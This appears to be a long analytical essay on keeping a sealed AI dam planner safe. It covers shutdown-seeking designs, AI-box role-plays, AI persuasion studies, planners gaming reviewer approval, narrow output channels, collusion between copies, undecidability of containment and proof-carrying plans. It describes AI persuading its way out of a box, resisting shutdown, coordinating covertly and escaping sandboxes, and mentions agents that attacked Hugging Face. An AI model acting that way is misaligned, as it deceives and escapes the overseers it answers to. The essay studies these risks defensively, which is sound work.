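An AI with almost any task has a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't finish the task once it is off. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops earlier work on shutdown-seeking AI and proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal and the task secondary. The AI could then reach its main goal without touching the outside world.

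The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, with a shutdown button in the space between them. The operators make the outer sandbox as strong as they can. They deliberately make the inner one weak enough that any ability that would worry them is enough to open it. If they fear that the AI might gain free access to the internet, they can set up a web page that shuts it down after a single visit. If they fear manipulation, they can provide puzzles about human psychology that are easier than manipulating a real person. The planner works on the dam unless it is dangerously capable, in which case it can reach the button and switches itself off.

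Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who follow this scheme never create a dangerous AI. For every dangerous level of ability, it needs four assumptions:

- some lower level is enough to open the inner sandbox;
- developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger;
- that AI goes straight to the button and presses it;
- the developers then stop building stronger systems.

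The last assumption may be the hardest to meet. A ministry that has promised its region a dam will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and start again. If it does this a few times, the safety valve will no longer work. Conitzer also worries that the AI might waste its time looking for the button, or that people might come to depend on the AI for years before it finds it.

Operators could instead promise to switch the planner off in return for good work, which suits a system that only has to write one plan. But the planner would want to satisfy its reviewers as soon as possible, so it would still have a reason to prefer a convincing plan to a good one.

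Shutting the planner down before anyone reads the plan may not be enough. Conitzer argues that the AI may write something designed to make its readers restart it outside the sandbox. It would have a reason to do this if it suspected that people might look at its work before the shutdown. A counterfactual oracle also switches off before people read its answer, so that design too depends on the AI believing that the operators will follow the procedure.

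### Whether training produces the intended motives

All these designs assume that the system pursues the objective it is given. BoMAI does so by definition, because its algorithm calculates which outputs maximise its reward. But developers of real systems train a neural network until it behaves well enough, and the network may end up with a different goal that also scored well during training.

A system can also be wrong about its incentives. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they had nothing to gain from it, so removing the real incentive to break out wouldn't have stopped them.

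Hudson lists several ways a predictor might come to steer the world without being trained to. It might learn to compare possible answers by their expected score. Developers or the market might keep the versions that do best in use, which could be the ones that influence results. Or a system trained only on past events, which its answers couldn't change, might behave differently once it knows its answers can change events.

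*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent answer to this question. It traces unintended goals to training an AI to imitate human text, which also teaches it human drives, and to rewarding its outputs for their effects on people. The proposed predictor would learn from a fixed body of data, and nobody could adjust it in response to what its answers had caused, even by choosing between saved versions based on how they did after release. Most text would be recorded in the data as a claim somebody made, so the predictor would have to explain why an author wrote "I must not be switched off" rather than imitate the sentence.

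Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and his co-authors bound the chance of this by

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

They group all possible predictors by how well each fits the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because a predictor would have to understate dangers in a coordinated way over many questions to cause serious harm, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards this.

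The disagreement is mostly about C. A single hidden goal learned by the network could produce all the coordinated errors at once, which would make them much less of a coincidence than the argument suggests. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a goal would have to appear either in the system's required written reasoning or as a pattern of wrong predictions, which training penalises. They concede that the network's unstated beliefs might go unnoticed. Their case that C is small also rests on argument, and they list requirements for labelling the data but don't give a finished method.

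The bound covers only the predictor, not mistakes caused by poor data or the safety of a larger system that uses the predictor to choose actions. A dam planner would be such a system, because some program has to propose designs and pick one. The ministry could still use the predictor, which has no goals of its own, to check a planner that may have some. The predictor would estimate how likely each proposed dam is to cause a disaster and hold back the riskiest plans.

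## Can the plan itself be used to influence the people who read it?

Suppose the box leaks nothing, whether through heat, timing or a cable left plugged in. The planner can then affect the valley only through its plan. But the plan is meant to get officials to move several towns and flood the land, and a planner with goals of its own could use what it writes to pursue them. Nobody can yet confirm that training has removed such goals, so the ministry needs to know how much the plan can sway its readers, and whether the ministry can limit that influence without making the plan useless.

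### The AI-box role-plays

The oldest evidence comes from role-plays in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002 and David McFadzean did so that July, though Yudkowsky had promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in the box for the whole session of at least two hours. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky writes that people later offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

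Yudkowsky made it a condition that the conversations stay secret, because he didn't want people to read a transcript and decide they would have acted differently. He has revealed only that he used no special trick and "did it the hard way". The secrecy makes the results hard to interpret. For example, he may have convinced a gatekeeper that a surprising result would make people take the risks of AI seriously, which would be a good reason to let him out in a game but not to release a real AI.

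Three wins in five games are too few to give a precise estimate of the AI player's chance of winning. If the games were independent trials with the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 15% to 95%. The games also differed, since the early gatekeepers said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, while the later ones struck Yudkowsky as merely curious. Other players have had mixed results. Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, and a gatekeeper described giving in in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

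Still, Yudkowsky's wins are more informative than his losses. If a human can get out in a couple of hours of typing, a more capable persuader presumably could too, but a human's failure is only weak evidence that such a persuader would fail.

The rules also helped the AI in ways that a ministry needn't copy. Gatekeepers had to decide alone. If one asked for a week to think, the game skipped ahead a week, and if one tested the AI's cure for cancer, the AI player made up the result. A commenter on one of the later games said that with a real AI, they would tell it that its argument sounded plausible, then sleep on it and ask other people. The ministry's reviewers can do all of that and run their own tests. But a gatekeeper only had to keep saying no, while the ministry wants a dam and hopes for a plan it can approve. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI also wins if the gatekeeper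 accepts a "Trojan Horse gift", with a third party as judge. This would be a much better test of isolated planning, but he left it to others to try.

### What experiments on persuasion have found

Much larger experiments now show how persuasive AI-written text can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

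The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiment, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A higher share of false claims barely increased people's suspicion that their partner was making things up.

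That result is worrying for anyone who has to review a thousand-page plan full of factual claims. A page limit should help, but only partly, because the AI moved people by nearly ten points even at human length and speed.

Chalmers's idea of telling the AI as little as possible about people might help less than one would hope. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), an experiment with 900 people, a version of GPT-4 that tailored its arguments to its opponent was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the debates that had a winner. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* and found that other factors mattered more than personalization. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompting by up to 27%. If the ministry trains its planner on which plans reviewers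 approve, it may unintentionally train the planner to persuade.

Approving a plan is an action, and AI can influence actions as well as opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effect of each type of conversation on opinions didn't predict its effect on signatures, so asking reviewers whether their views had changed might miss an effect on their votes. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an AI that promoted sponsored books raised the share of people who chose one from 22% to 61%, with about 400 people in each condition. Picking a valley from a shortlist is a similar choice, though reviewers may take more care over it.

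In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. One reason is that the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the stealth group never saw it mentioned. The reviewers of a dam plan read about the dam all day, so the 0.36 figure is probably a better guide to their situation.

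Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors went back to 2,782 people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. So the ministry could have reviewers read the plan, then wait some months before voting. But the delay is a drawback in itself, and it might achieve little if everyone reread the plan just before the vote.

The people in these experiments were members of the public with little at stake, and engineers who review dams for a living may be harder to sway. The British data offer weak evidence of this, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Experience with a particular planner might also help, but only if reviewers find out when it was wrong, which for a dam may not happen until the reservoir is full. In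 *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned how far to trust an AI adviser only if they got the correct answers afterwards.

### How much a short answer can carry

If the danger comes partly from the amount of text, the ministry could allow less of it. An AI that can only answer "yes" or "no" can't flatter its reader or hide a false claim among thirty true ones. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued for narrow outputs in their 2012 paper on oracle AIs.

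The table shows how quickly the number of possible messages grows. The last two columns are illustrative. One gives the time needed to read every possible message at one minute each. The other gives the chance that at least one possible message is seriously harmful, assuming each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being so.

| Output | Bits | Possible messages | Time to read them all | Chance that a harmful one exists |
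|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 1 | 2 | 2 minutes | 0.0002% |
| A choice of eight valleys | 3 | 8 | 8 minutes | 0.0008% |
| Ten yes/no answers | 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | 0.1% |
| Twenty yes/no answers | 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years without a break | 65% |
| A ten-page plan | About 30,000 | A number with about 9,000 digits | Impossible | Practically 100% |

The figure for the plan assumes 5,000 words, or about 30,000 characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information.

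With ten answers, people can check every possible message in advance and remove the bad ones, as they do for Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth oracle. With twenty, there are too many messages to check realistically, and the planner could probably find a harmful one. There are far more possible ten-page plans, so people can only judge the one they receive.

However, the number of bits limits only how many outcomes the planner can choose between, not how much is at stake. One bit is enough to decide whether a valley floods. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that even an oracle restricted to terse answers could push events in a direction it had chosen. Suppose the ministry splits its list of eight valleys in half, asks which half is better, and repeats this until one remains. With three plausible answers, the planner can put the dam in any of the eight without having to persuade anybody,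 because the ministry has already decided to take its advice.

### Selection for approval

A planner can also exploit its readers' mistakes without wanting to deceive them. Suppose it drafts many plans, predicts how reviewers would rate each one, and submits the plan with the highest predicted rating. That plan may rate highly because it is good or because it contains a mistake that reviewers won't notice, and the search doesn't distinguish between the two.

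For example, suppose that one plan in 100,000 contains an error that makes it look better than any sound plan, such as an understated cost that nobody will check. A planner that considers a thousand plans has about a 1% chance of finding one. If it considers a million, it will almost certainly find one and submit it, even though the planner is no less honest and the reviewers are no less careful.

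Demanding requests make the problem worse. Suppose the ministry wants a dam so cheap that only one plan in a million would deliver it, while another ten in a million only seem to because they contain an error. The reviewers in the toy model catch 80% of bad plans and pass 90% of good ones, so for every million drafts they would pass an average of two flawed plans and 0.9 sound ones. About 69% of the plans they approved would be flawed, compared with about 1.2% when one plan in twenty was bad to begin with.

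Yudkowsky argued about this with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had proposed "approval-directed" agents. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, that always takes the action it expects its overseer, Hugh, to rate most highly after thinking it over at length. Christiano expected this design to fail mildly. If Hugh didn't bother to rate carefully, Arthur would do sloppy work, but it would have no secret goal to protect.

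In the discussion on Arbital, Yudkowsky warned that a search for acceptable plans might turn up a fatal one. He expected Christiano to keep patching the design, and expected to keep finding that the patched version killed its operator. Christiano replied that mistakes about what people want don't usually look like malice, and that even a crude model of Hugh would predict that he doesn't want to die. He accepted that something might go wrong if a system optimized its plans to get past a test for objectionable ones, but he thought a system should never do this.

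This could easily happen in isolated planning. A ministry that trains its planner on reviewers' verdicts, or keeps whichever planner gets the most approvals, is optimizing plans to pass review. So Yudkowsky's objection may apply here even if Christiano was right about his own design.

Christiano's further answer was to make the agent's thinking approval-directed too. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for gaps in his own judgment, so an agent that took only approved steps in its reasoning would never start one. It isn't clear that anyone can build such an agent. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether an intelligent agent of this kind could avoid pursuing goals internally.

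Yudkowsky also worried that small errors in predicting people would add up. Suppose that in each round of planning, there is a 1% chance that a real reviewer would raise a vital objection. A system that always predicts the most likely response would predict no objection in every round and be right 99% of the time. Over 100 independent rounds, the real reviewer would have about a 63% chance of objecting at least once, while the predicted reviewer never would. A system that sampled its predictions with the right probabilities would avoid this particular error, but the risk of such errors is still a good reason for the ministry to keep asking real people.

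Christiano thought much of the disagreement was empirical. He wanted people to reject plans with huge side effects and let the system learn to avoid them. Arbital records Yudkowsky's worry that the decisive test might come too late. A small system might seem to have learned this only because its test problems closely resembled its training problems. Its success wouldn't show what a far more capable system would do with plans unlike anything its reviewers had seen. He didn't object to trying both approaches at once.

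### Can a safe channel be useful?

A narrower channel would give the planner fewer ways to exploit its readers, but Yudkowsky thinks it would also remove most of the reason for using the AI. Arbital's example is a system that can only tell people whether a theorem they specify has a proof. People could perhaps trust that information, but nobody knows how to save the world with it.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares take the argument further in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete is safe but useless. If it can instead talk to one person, Alice, who uses its instructions to build technology she doesn't fully understand, then it can act on the world through her. This is true even if she is very hard to manipulate, because following the instructions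 is her job.

A narrow channel can still be useful, as a recent result in mathematics shows. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Two organizations that support the proof-checking software Lean endorsed the proof the next day. Several days later it still lacked a complete human explanation, as Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported. One bit from a trustworthy checker would have been enough to tell mathematicians that the hypothesis was true, even though they did not yet have a full explanation of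 why.

Claude also could not influence what that bit meant. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) reported in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* that Alpöge had proved the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Lean's mathematical library, where experts had repeatedly checked it.

This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was asking for something that would change the course of larger events. Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous AI. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* replied to the claim that mathematical provers wouldn't help at all, but even its writer considered only two or three of the ideas practical in the near term. A commenter found just one plausible, and pointed out that it would first require formal definitions of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

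A more ambitious proposal, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, would get whole designs out of the box safely. People write a mathematical specification and ask for the shortest design that satisfies it, taking the first in alphabetical order if there is a tie, so there is only one correct answer. They then extract the design with yes/no questions, such as whether one exists that is shorter than n bits or begins with a certain string. A checker confirms every answer before it leaves the box. The risk of manipulation depends on how many bits the AI is free to choose, and here it chooses none, even though the finished design may be thousands of bits long.

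The AI can still choose when to answer, but operators can hide the timing by releasing every answer at a fixed time. It can also decline to answer, and people may be unable to tell whether it couldn't solve the problem or didn't want to. If it can stay silent on any of twenty questions, it has 1,048,576 patterns of silence to choose from, as many as if it could freely answer yes or no to each. The proposal treats this as a potentially fatal obstacle. People could stop using an AI they suspected of holding back, or decide in advance how each response would affect their next question. The dam faces a more basic obstacle because nobody can mathematically specify the best valley to flood, even though engineers may be able to specify a stable wall.

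Another reply to Yudkowsky is that some useful plans are short. "Drill under the eastern abutment before pouring any concrete" is about sixty characters. If the drillers find a fault, the advice may have saved the towns downstream, and if they don't, the ministry has paid for one unnecessary borehole. The advice is valuable because checking for a fault in one place is much easier than knowing where to look. Such advice could still steer the decision a little. An AI that sent drillers to only seven of the eight valleys would probably make the eighth look better than it is.

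People have built dams for thousands of years, so the ministry could have its own engineers write the plan and use the AI only for hints like this. Yudkowsky's dilemma therefore seems much less serious for an ordinary dam than for the technology he and Soares have in mind, which no human could invent or fully check.

### Comparing several planners

The ministry could also put the same question to several sealed planners and compare their answers. If each of three planners has a 5% chance of overlooking a dangerous fault, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

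But planners trained on similar data, and given the same geological survey, will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each planner still has a 5% chance of overlooking the fault, but there is a 2% chance that something they share, such as an error in the survey, causes them all to overlook it. Their other errors are independent. All three then overlook the fault about 2% of the time, 160 times as often as if all their errors were independent. Adding more planners can't bring this below 2%. A second survey, given to only some of the planners, would be more useful.

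Correlated goals are also a problem. Sealed planners can't set up a message board as OpenAI's agents did, but they may be able to coordinate without one. If two copies of the same system share the goal of building the dam in a certain valley, each can predict what the other will recommend.

Christiano had suggested that a slightly less intelligent AI should filter what stronger AIs wrote before a person read it. He withdrew the suggestion in Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* because the stronger AIs might implicitly communicate with the filter. In the scheme he kept, one AI proposes an action and another decides whether to challenge it, with a person occasionally scoring both. If the first AI tries to deceive the person, the second can point this out, but it may not get the chance if the first threatens the person or breaks into the computer that records the approval. Christiano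 said it was unclear how well the scheme would work once the AIs were much more intelligent than the people using them.

Comparing two planners' answers works best for narrow questions. Two honest planners will almost never write the same ten-page plan, so differences between their plans are hard to interpret. If both must choose one of eight valleys, agreement is easy to recognise, although planners choosing at random would still agree one time in eight.

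Reviewers may also put too much weight on agreement between AIs. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people found an AI more persuasive after seeing it convince a second AI than after seeing the second AI resist. Neither case differed significantly from the control condition, so the effect may be modest. The ministry could guard against it by having reviewers write down their own opinion of a plan before they learn whether the other planners agreed.

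## Can reviewers tell whether a plan is safe before it is carried out?

Reviewers make mistakes even when nobody is trying to influence them. They may approve a plan for a dam that sits on a fault line, or reject a sound plan because the drawings confuse them. Their approval, like the result of a medical test for a rare disease, can therefore be wrong. The probability that an approved plan is safe depends on how often reviewers make mistakes and on what share of the plans they review are unsafe.

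### What an approval is worth

In the toy model of the dam, 5% of plans are bad, and reviewers catch 80% of the bad plans and pass 90% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 plans, they would approve 10 of the 50 bad ones and 855 of the 950 good ones, so about 1.2% of the approved plans would be bad. If they caught only 20% of the bad plans, they would approve 40 of them, and about 4.5% of the approved plans would be bad, compared with 5% if the ministry approved every plan.

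In general, an approval multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by

(1 − s) / g,

where s is the share of bad plans that reviewers catch and g is the share of good plans that they pass. This is about 0.22 for the better reviewers and 0.89 for the worse ones. Reviewers who caught 10% of bad plans and passed 90% of good ones would score exactly 1. They would turn down a tenth of all plans and might look strict, but their approval would tell the ministry nothing.

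Even the better reviewers are usually wrong when they refuse a plan. Out of 1,000 plans, they turn down 135, of which 95 are good. If a ministry under pressure to build decides that the reviewers are too fussy and tells them to pass more plans, they will probably pass more bad ones too.

The ministry also has to estimate s without waiting for dams to fail. It could plant errors in some plans and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so the share of bad plans among those they approve could be anything from about 0.15% to 3%. A planner's own mistakes may also be harder to spot than errors somebody thought to plant, especially if it has searched for plans that reviewers will approve.

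*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar complaint about testing AI systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a long clean record can be weak evidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but a car with exactly that rate would still have a 37% chance of a clean record. The record may also stop applying if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. A ministry could never compile a comparable record for dams, because it will never have a million of them to test.

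### What a preview leaves out

Reviewers can't read about everything a dam will change. If the planner predicts 2,000 effects and the ministry has time to discuss only 20, the planner chooses which 20 to include in the preview.

Grace objects in *Superintelligence 15* that a planner with a mistaken idea of what people value doesn't know which details to point out. She assumes that the planner understands people fairly well, so the details that would ruin the outcome are unlikely to be blatant. A preview then helps only when the planner knows that a feature might bother people but isn't sure whether it would. For example, it may know that graves matter and ask whether families would accept moving them. But if it thinks of every flood as damage, it will list the end of the spring floods among the dam's benefits, without warning anyone that farmers downstream rely on those floods to bring fresh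 silt to their meadows.

The farmers would notice if someone asked them. A public inquiry lets people choose their own questions, and for a dam this probably makes up for much of what a preview leaves out. An inquiry would work less well for a plan whose effects are outside anyone's experience.

AI could also help look for the gaps. davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* sketches a design that includes AI services that search for futures that meet every requirement written down so far but that people would probably hate. Such a service might find a future with perfect flood control and barren meadows, and people could then add the missing requirement. It still needs some idea of what people hate, so Grace's objection applies again if the service shares the planner's mistake. But its job is easier than the planner's, because it only has to suspect that people might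 object, and a false alarm wastes little more than reading time.

### A judge who may only refuse

Yudkowsky's "Last Judge" of 2004 could only accept or refuse the predicted outcome. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains this limit: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The AI was supposed to act on what humanity as a whole would want, so programmers who adjusted the result to their own taste would in effect be taking over the world. A veto is allowed because anyone may decline to take part in something, and a refusal before the AI starts leaves humanity no worse off. The judge also has to say yes before anything happens, so nobody can treat silence as consent.

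However, reviewers can steer the outcome by rejecting enough plans. Yudkowsky would have let the programmers try about three different designs, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6), but he thought they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen. Similarly, a ministry that rejects every plan until one names the valley it had in mind has chosen one valley out of eight without writing a comment.

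His argument is weaker for a dam, because steering is part of a ministry's job. It applies better to the engineers on the review panel, who have no authority to decide whose farms to flood. The planner also learns at most one bit about its reviewers from a bare veto, far less than it would from written comments, but it may then repeat its mistake in the next draft.

A later post on the forum LessWrong, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, argues that people with a veto still have to work out which goal the AI should have. The judge's off switch might not work, or reckless people who were sure of their goal might remove it. Even careful people might persuade themselves that the judge was faulty and disable the switch if the judge kept refusing while a rival was about to launch something worse.

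The judge might also approve a bad goal. The judge in the post is an idealised version of a person, worked out by a computer. If the designers made the same mistaken assumption in defining both the judge and the AI's goal, the judge may see nothing wrong. Human reviewers can have this problem too. If the ministry asks for the cheapest possible electricity and its reviewers check the plan against that request, they could approve a dam that destroys the fishery downstream.

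A veto that works could make things worse, because it prevents the accidents that might have stopped people from reaching a bad goal. Reviewers who make sure the wall will hold help a government that wants to drive a minority out of the valley. The post doesn't oppose vetoes, though. It compares them to seatbelts, which are useful to a sensible driver but dangerous to one who thinks they give complete protection.

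### No algorithm can judge every program

There is a mathematical limit on how reliably a program could review plans in place of a person. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will harm people.

The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If there were such an algorithm, someone could write a program that asks the algorithm about itself and then does the opposite of the answer. The proof about harm has four steps:

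1. Suppose that an algorithm, Harm(R, D), always says correctly whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I without affecting anyone and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T stops, so it harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. Harm's answer about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. No algorithm can do this for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

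Despite the paper's title, this theorem is about review, not about whether sealed environments leak. Step 2 assumes that T runs in perfect isolation. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise", so the theorem depends on the requirement to let every harmless program through.

A reviewer can drop that requirement and reject whatever nobody has proved safe. HaltHarm would then pass only if it came with a proof that T never stops. Such a reviewer must reject some harmless programs, because one that always gave an answer, never passed a harmful program and passed every harmless one would be the algorithm that the theorem shows can't exist. Undecidability therefore makes review less useful but not necessarily less safe. Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can contain a powerful AI, also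 notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof rules out only a method that works for arbitrary programs.

The loss of usefulness may be tolerable. Suppose a demand for proof stops every bad dam plan but also half of the good ones. In the toy model, with 5% bad plans and the same delay, acting after review is then worth 42.5, compared with −19.5 with the original reviewers. The value would stay positive as long as more than about 5% of good plans passed.

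Alfonseca and colleagues expected this kind of reply. They point out that formal verification, mathematically proving that a program behaves as intended, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence would have to be far more general to help with epidemics or climate change. This is a good objection to verifying the planner. In isolated planning, however, people approve the plan, which can be much simpler than the system that wrote it. A dam plan consists of drawings, a schedule and perhaps a program to control the gates, and the ministry can insist on a gate program simple enough to verify. The objection is much stronger for a sovereign, because approving its plan also releases the planner.

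A particular case of an undecidable problem may still be solvable. To show how hard such questions are, Alfonseca and colleagues describe busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many marks as possible before stopping. In 2016, about 40 candidates with five internal states seemed never to stop, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled all of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

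### Plans that come with proofs

In the theorem, harm is an explicit step in a program. Nothing in a river carries such a label, so before anyone can prove that a dam is safe, people have to define "safe" and describe the river mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues call their general approach "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

- a world model, which here is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world;
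- a safety specification, which defines the effects people are willing to accept;
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

People are usually unsure how the world works, so the world model can be a whole set of models, M. One form of the guarantee is that, for every model m in M,

P_m(the plan violates the specification) ≤ ε,

where P_m is the probability according to m, and ε is the largest risk people will accept. Above some level of danger, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to have to show that their systems are safe. They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

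Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, had set out an earlier version of the idea in the open agency architecture, which keeps modelling, planning and acting separate. For the dam, it might work like this:

1. People build a model of the river, the rock and the region with help from AI, and record who has reviewed each part.
2. They write a specification, such as a limit on the chance that water will ever flow over the top of the dam.
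3. A planner searches for a plan that meets the specification and for a proof that it does.
4. A small checker goes through the proof and rejects it if any step is invalid.
5. Representatives of the people affected read reports about the plan and about what would happen without it, then decide together whether to go ahead.

The checker can be small because it is often much easier to check a proof than to find one. Suppose the reservoir must never rise above 120 metres. In the model, the water rises by at most one metre an hour, and not at all while the gates are fully open. The planner proposes to check the level every hour and, if the level is 118 metres or more, keep the gates fully open for the next hour. If the level is below 118 metres at one check, it will be below 119 at the next. If the level is between 118 and 119, the gates are kept fully open and the water doesn't rise. So a reservoir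 that starts below 118 metres never reaches 119. The checker only has to confirm the starting level and those two cases, instead of simulating every possible series of storms.

This works without anyone having to trust the planner. In davidad's design, AI methods can make checking faster but can't make the checker accept a false proof. To get one accepted, a dishonest planner would have to find a bug in the checker, which is a good reason to keep the checker small. Davidad also argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that such a checker is much harder to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

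The design depends on several hypotheses. Scientists must be able to build a model that is accurate enough and that people understand. People must be able to state conditions that rule out catastrophe. AI must be able to find the proofs soon enough for people to adopt the method. Davidad also assumes that planners that work only within a fixed time limit won't try to lock in their control. Davidad expects that if any of these hypotheses is false, people will discover this before deployment, so the project will fail without causing a catastrophe. That seems right for missing proofs, since nobody builds the dam without a proof. It is less convincing for a model that people wrongly believe to be accurate, because they might not discover the error until the reservoir was full.

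Reviewers would have to judge the model and the specification instead of finding every engineering mistake in a thousand-page plan. Davidad anticipates the objection that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long, and replies that a good specification may be surprisingly short and that at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines of Google's code. But Google can correct a faulty line after it causes trouble, which a ministry couldn't do after a plan had flooded a valley.

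Still, people can write a specification before they have seen any plan or heard a planner argue for a particular valley, and they can reuse it for every draft. Much of this advantage would disappear if the planner helped write the model that people used to judge its plans.

### What a dam's proof would cover

Suppose the specification says that in any year, the chance of water flowing over the dam must be at most 1 in 10,000. In the world model, the chance that the year's largest flood exceeds x cubic metres per second is

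e^(−x/μ),

where μ is the average size of the year's largest flood. Hydrologists aren't sure of μ, so the model allows anything from 800 to 1,000. The planner proposes a spillway, the channel that carries excess water past the dam, with a capacity of 10,000. For simplicity, the dam overflows whenever a flood exceeds that capacity. The figures are illustrative.

| Average largest flood (μ) | Chance of overflow in a year | Covered by the proof? |
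|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 in 268,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | Yes |
| 1,300 | 1 in 2,200 | No |

The proof only needs to consider the model's worst case, μ = 1,000, where the dam easily meets the limit. But if people clear the forests upstream, rain could run off faster and raise μ to 1,300. The dam would then have about a 4.5% chance of overflowing at least once in a century, more than four times what the specification allows. The proof would still be valid, because it only covers rivers with a μ between 800 and 1,000.

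The ministry could widen the model to cover a larger range of values for μ. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a world model should, where feasible, allow for more than will really happen. Covering values of μ up to 1,300 would require a spillway capacity of about 12,000, which costs more. If the model put no limit on μ, no spillway would be large enough, and the checker would reject every dam.

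Widening a range doesn't help with something the model leaves out. At the Vajont dam in Italy in 1963, a mountainside slid into the reservoir and pushed a huge wave over the top, killing about 2,000 people. The dam stayed standing, so a proof that it could bear the weight of the water would have been correct. davidad proposes AI services that look for events the model allows but people would find surprising. These could expose a model that permits something absurd, but they wouldn't find a landslide if the model didn't include them.

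Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe to use. A model could predict a river's behavior well for thirty ordinary years and still be badly wrong about a severe flood.

In the toy model, requiring proof is worth 42.5 if it stops half of the good plans and every bad one. If one bad plan in ten gets through because its flaw is missing from the world model, the value falls to −7.5. A commenter on davidad's proposal argues that any system capable of finding such plans also makes the theorem less reliable, since it may find whatever the model overlooks. Davidad's answer is to use a set of models broad enough that a harmful trick shows up in at least one of them. The commenter thought a great deal depended on this step and wanted to see it work in a small example first.

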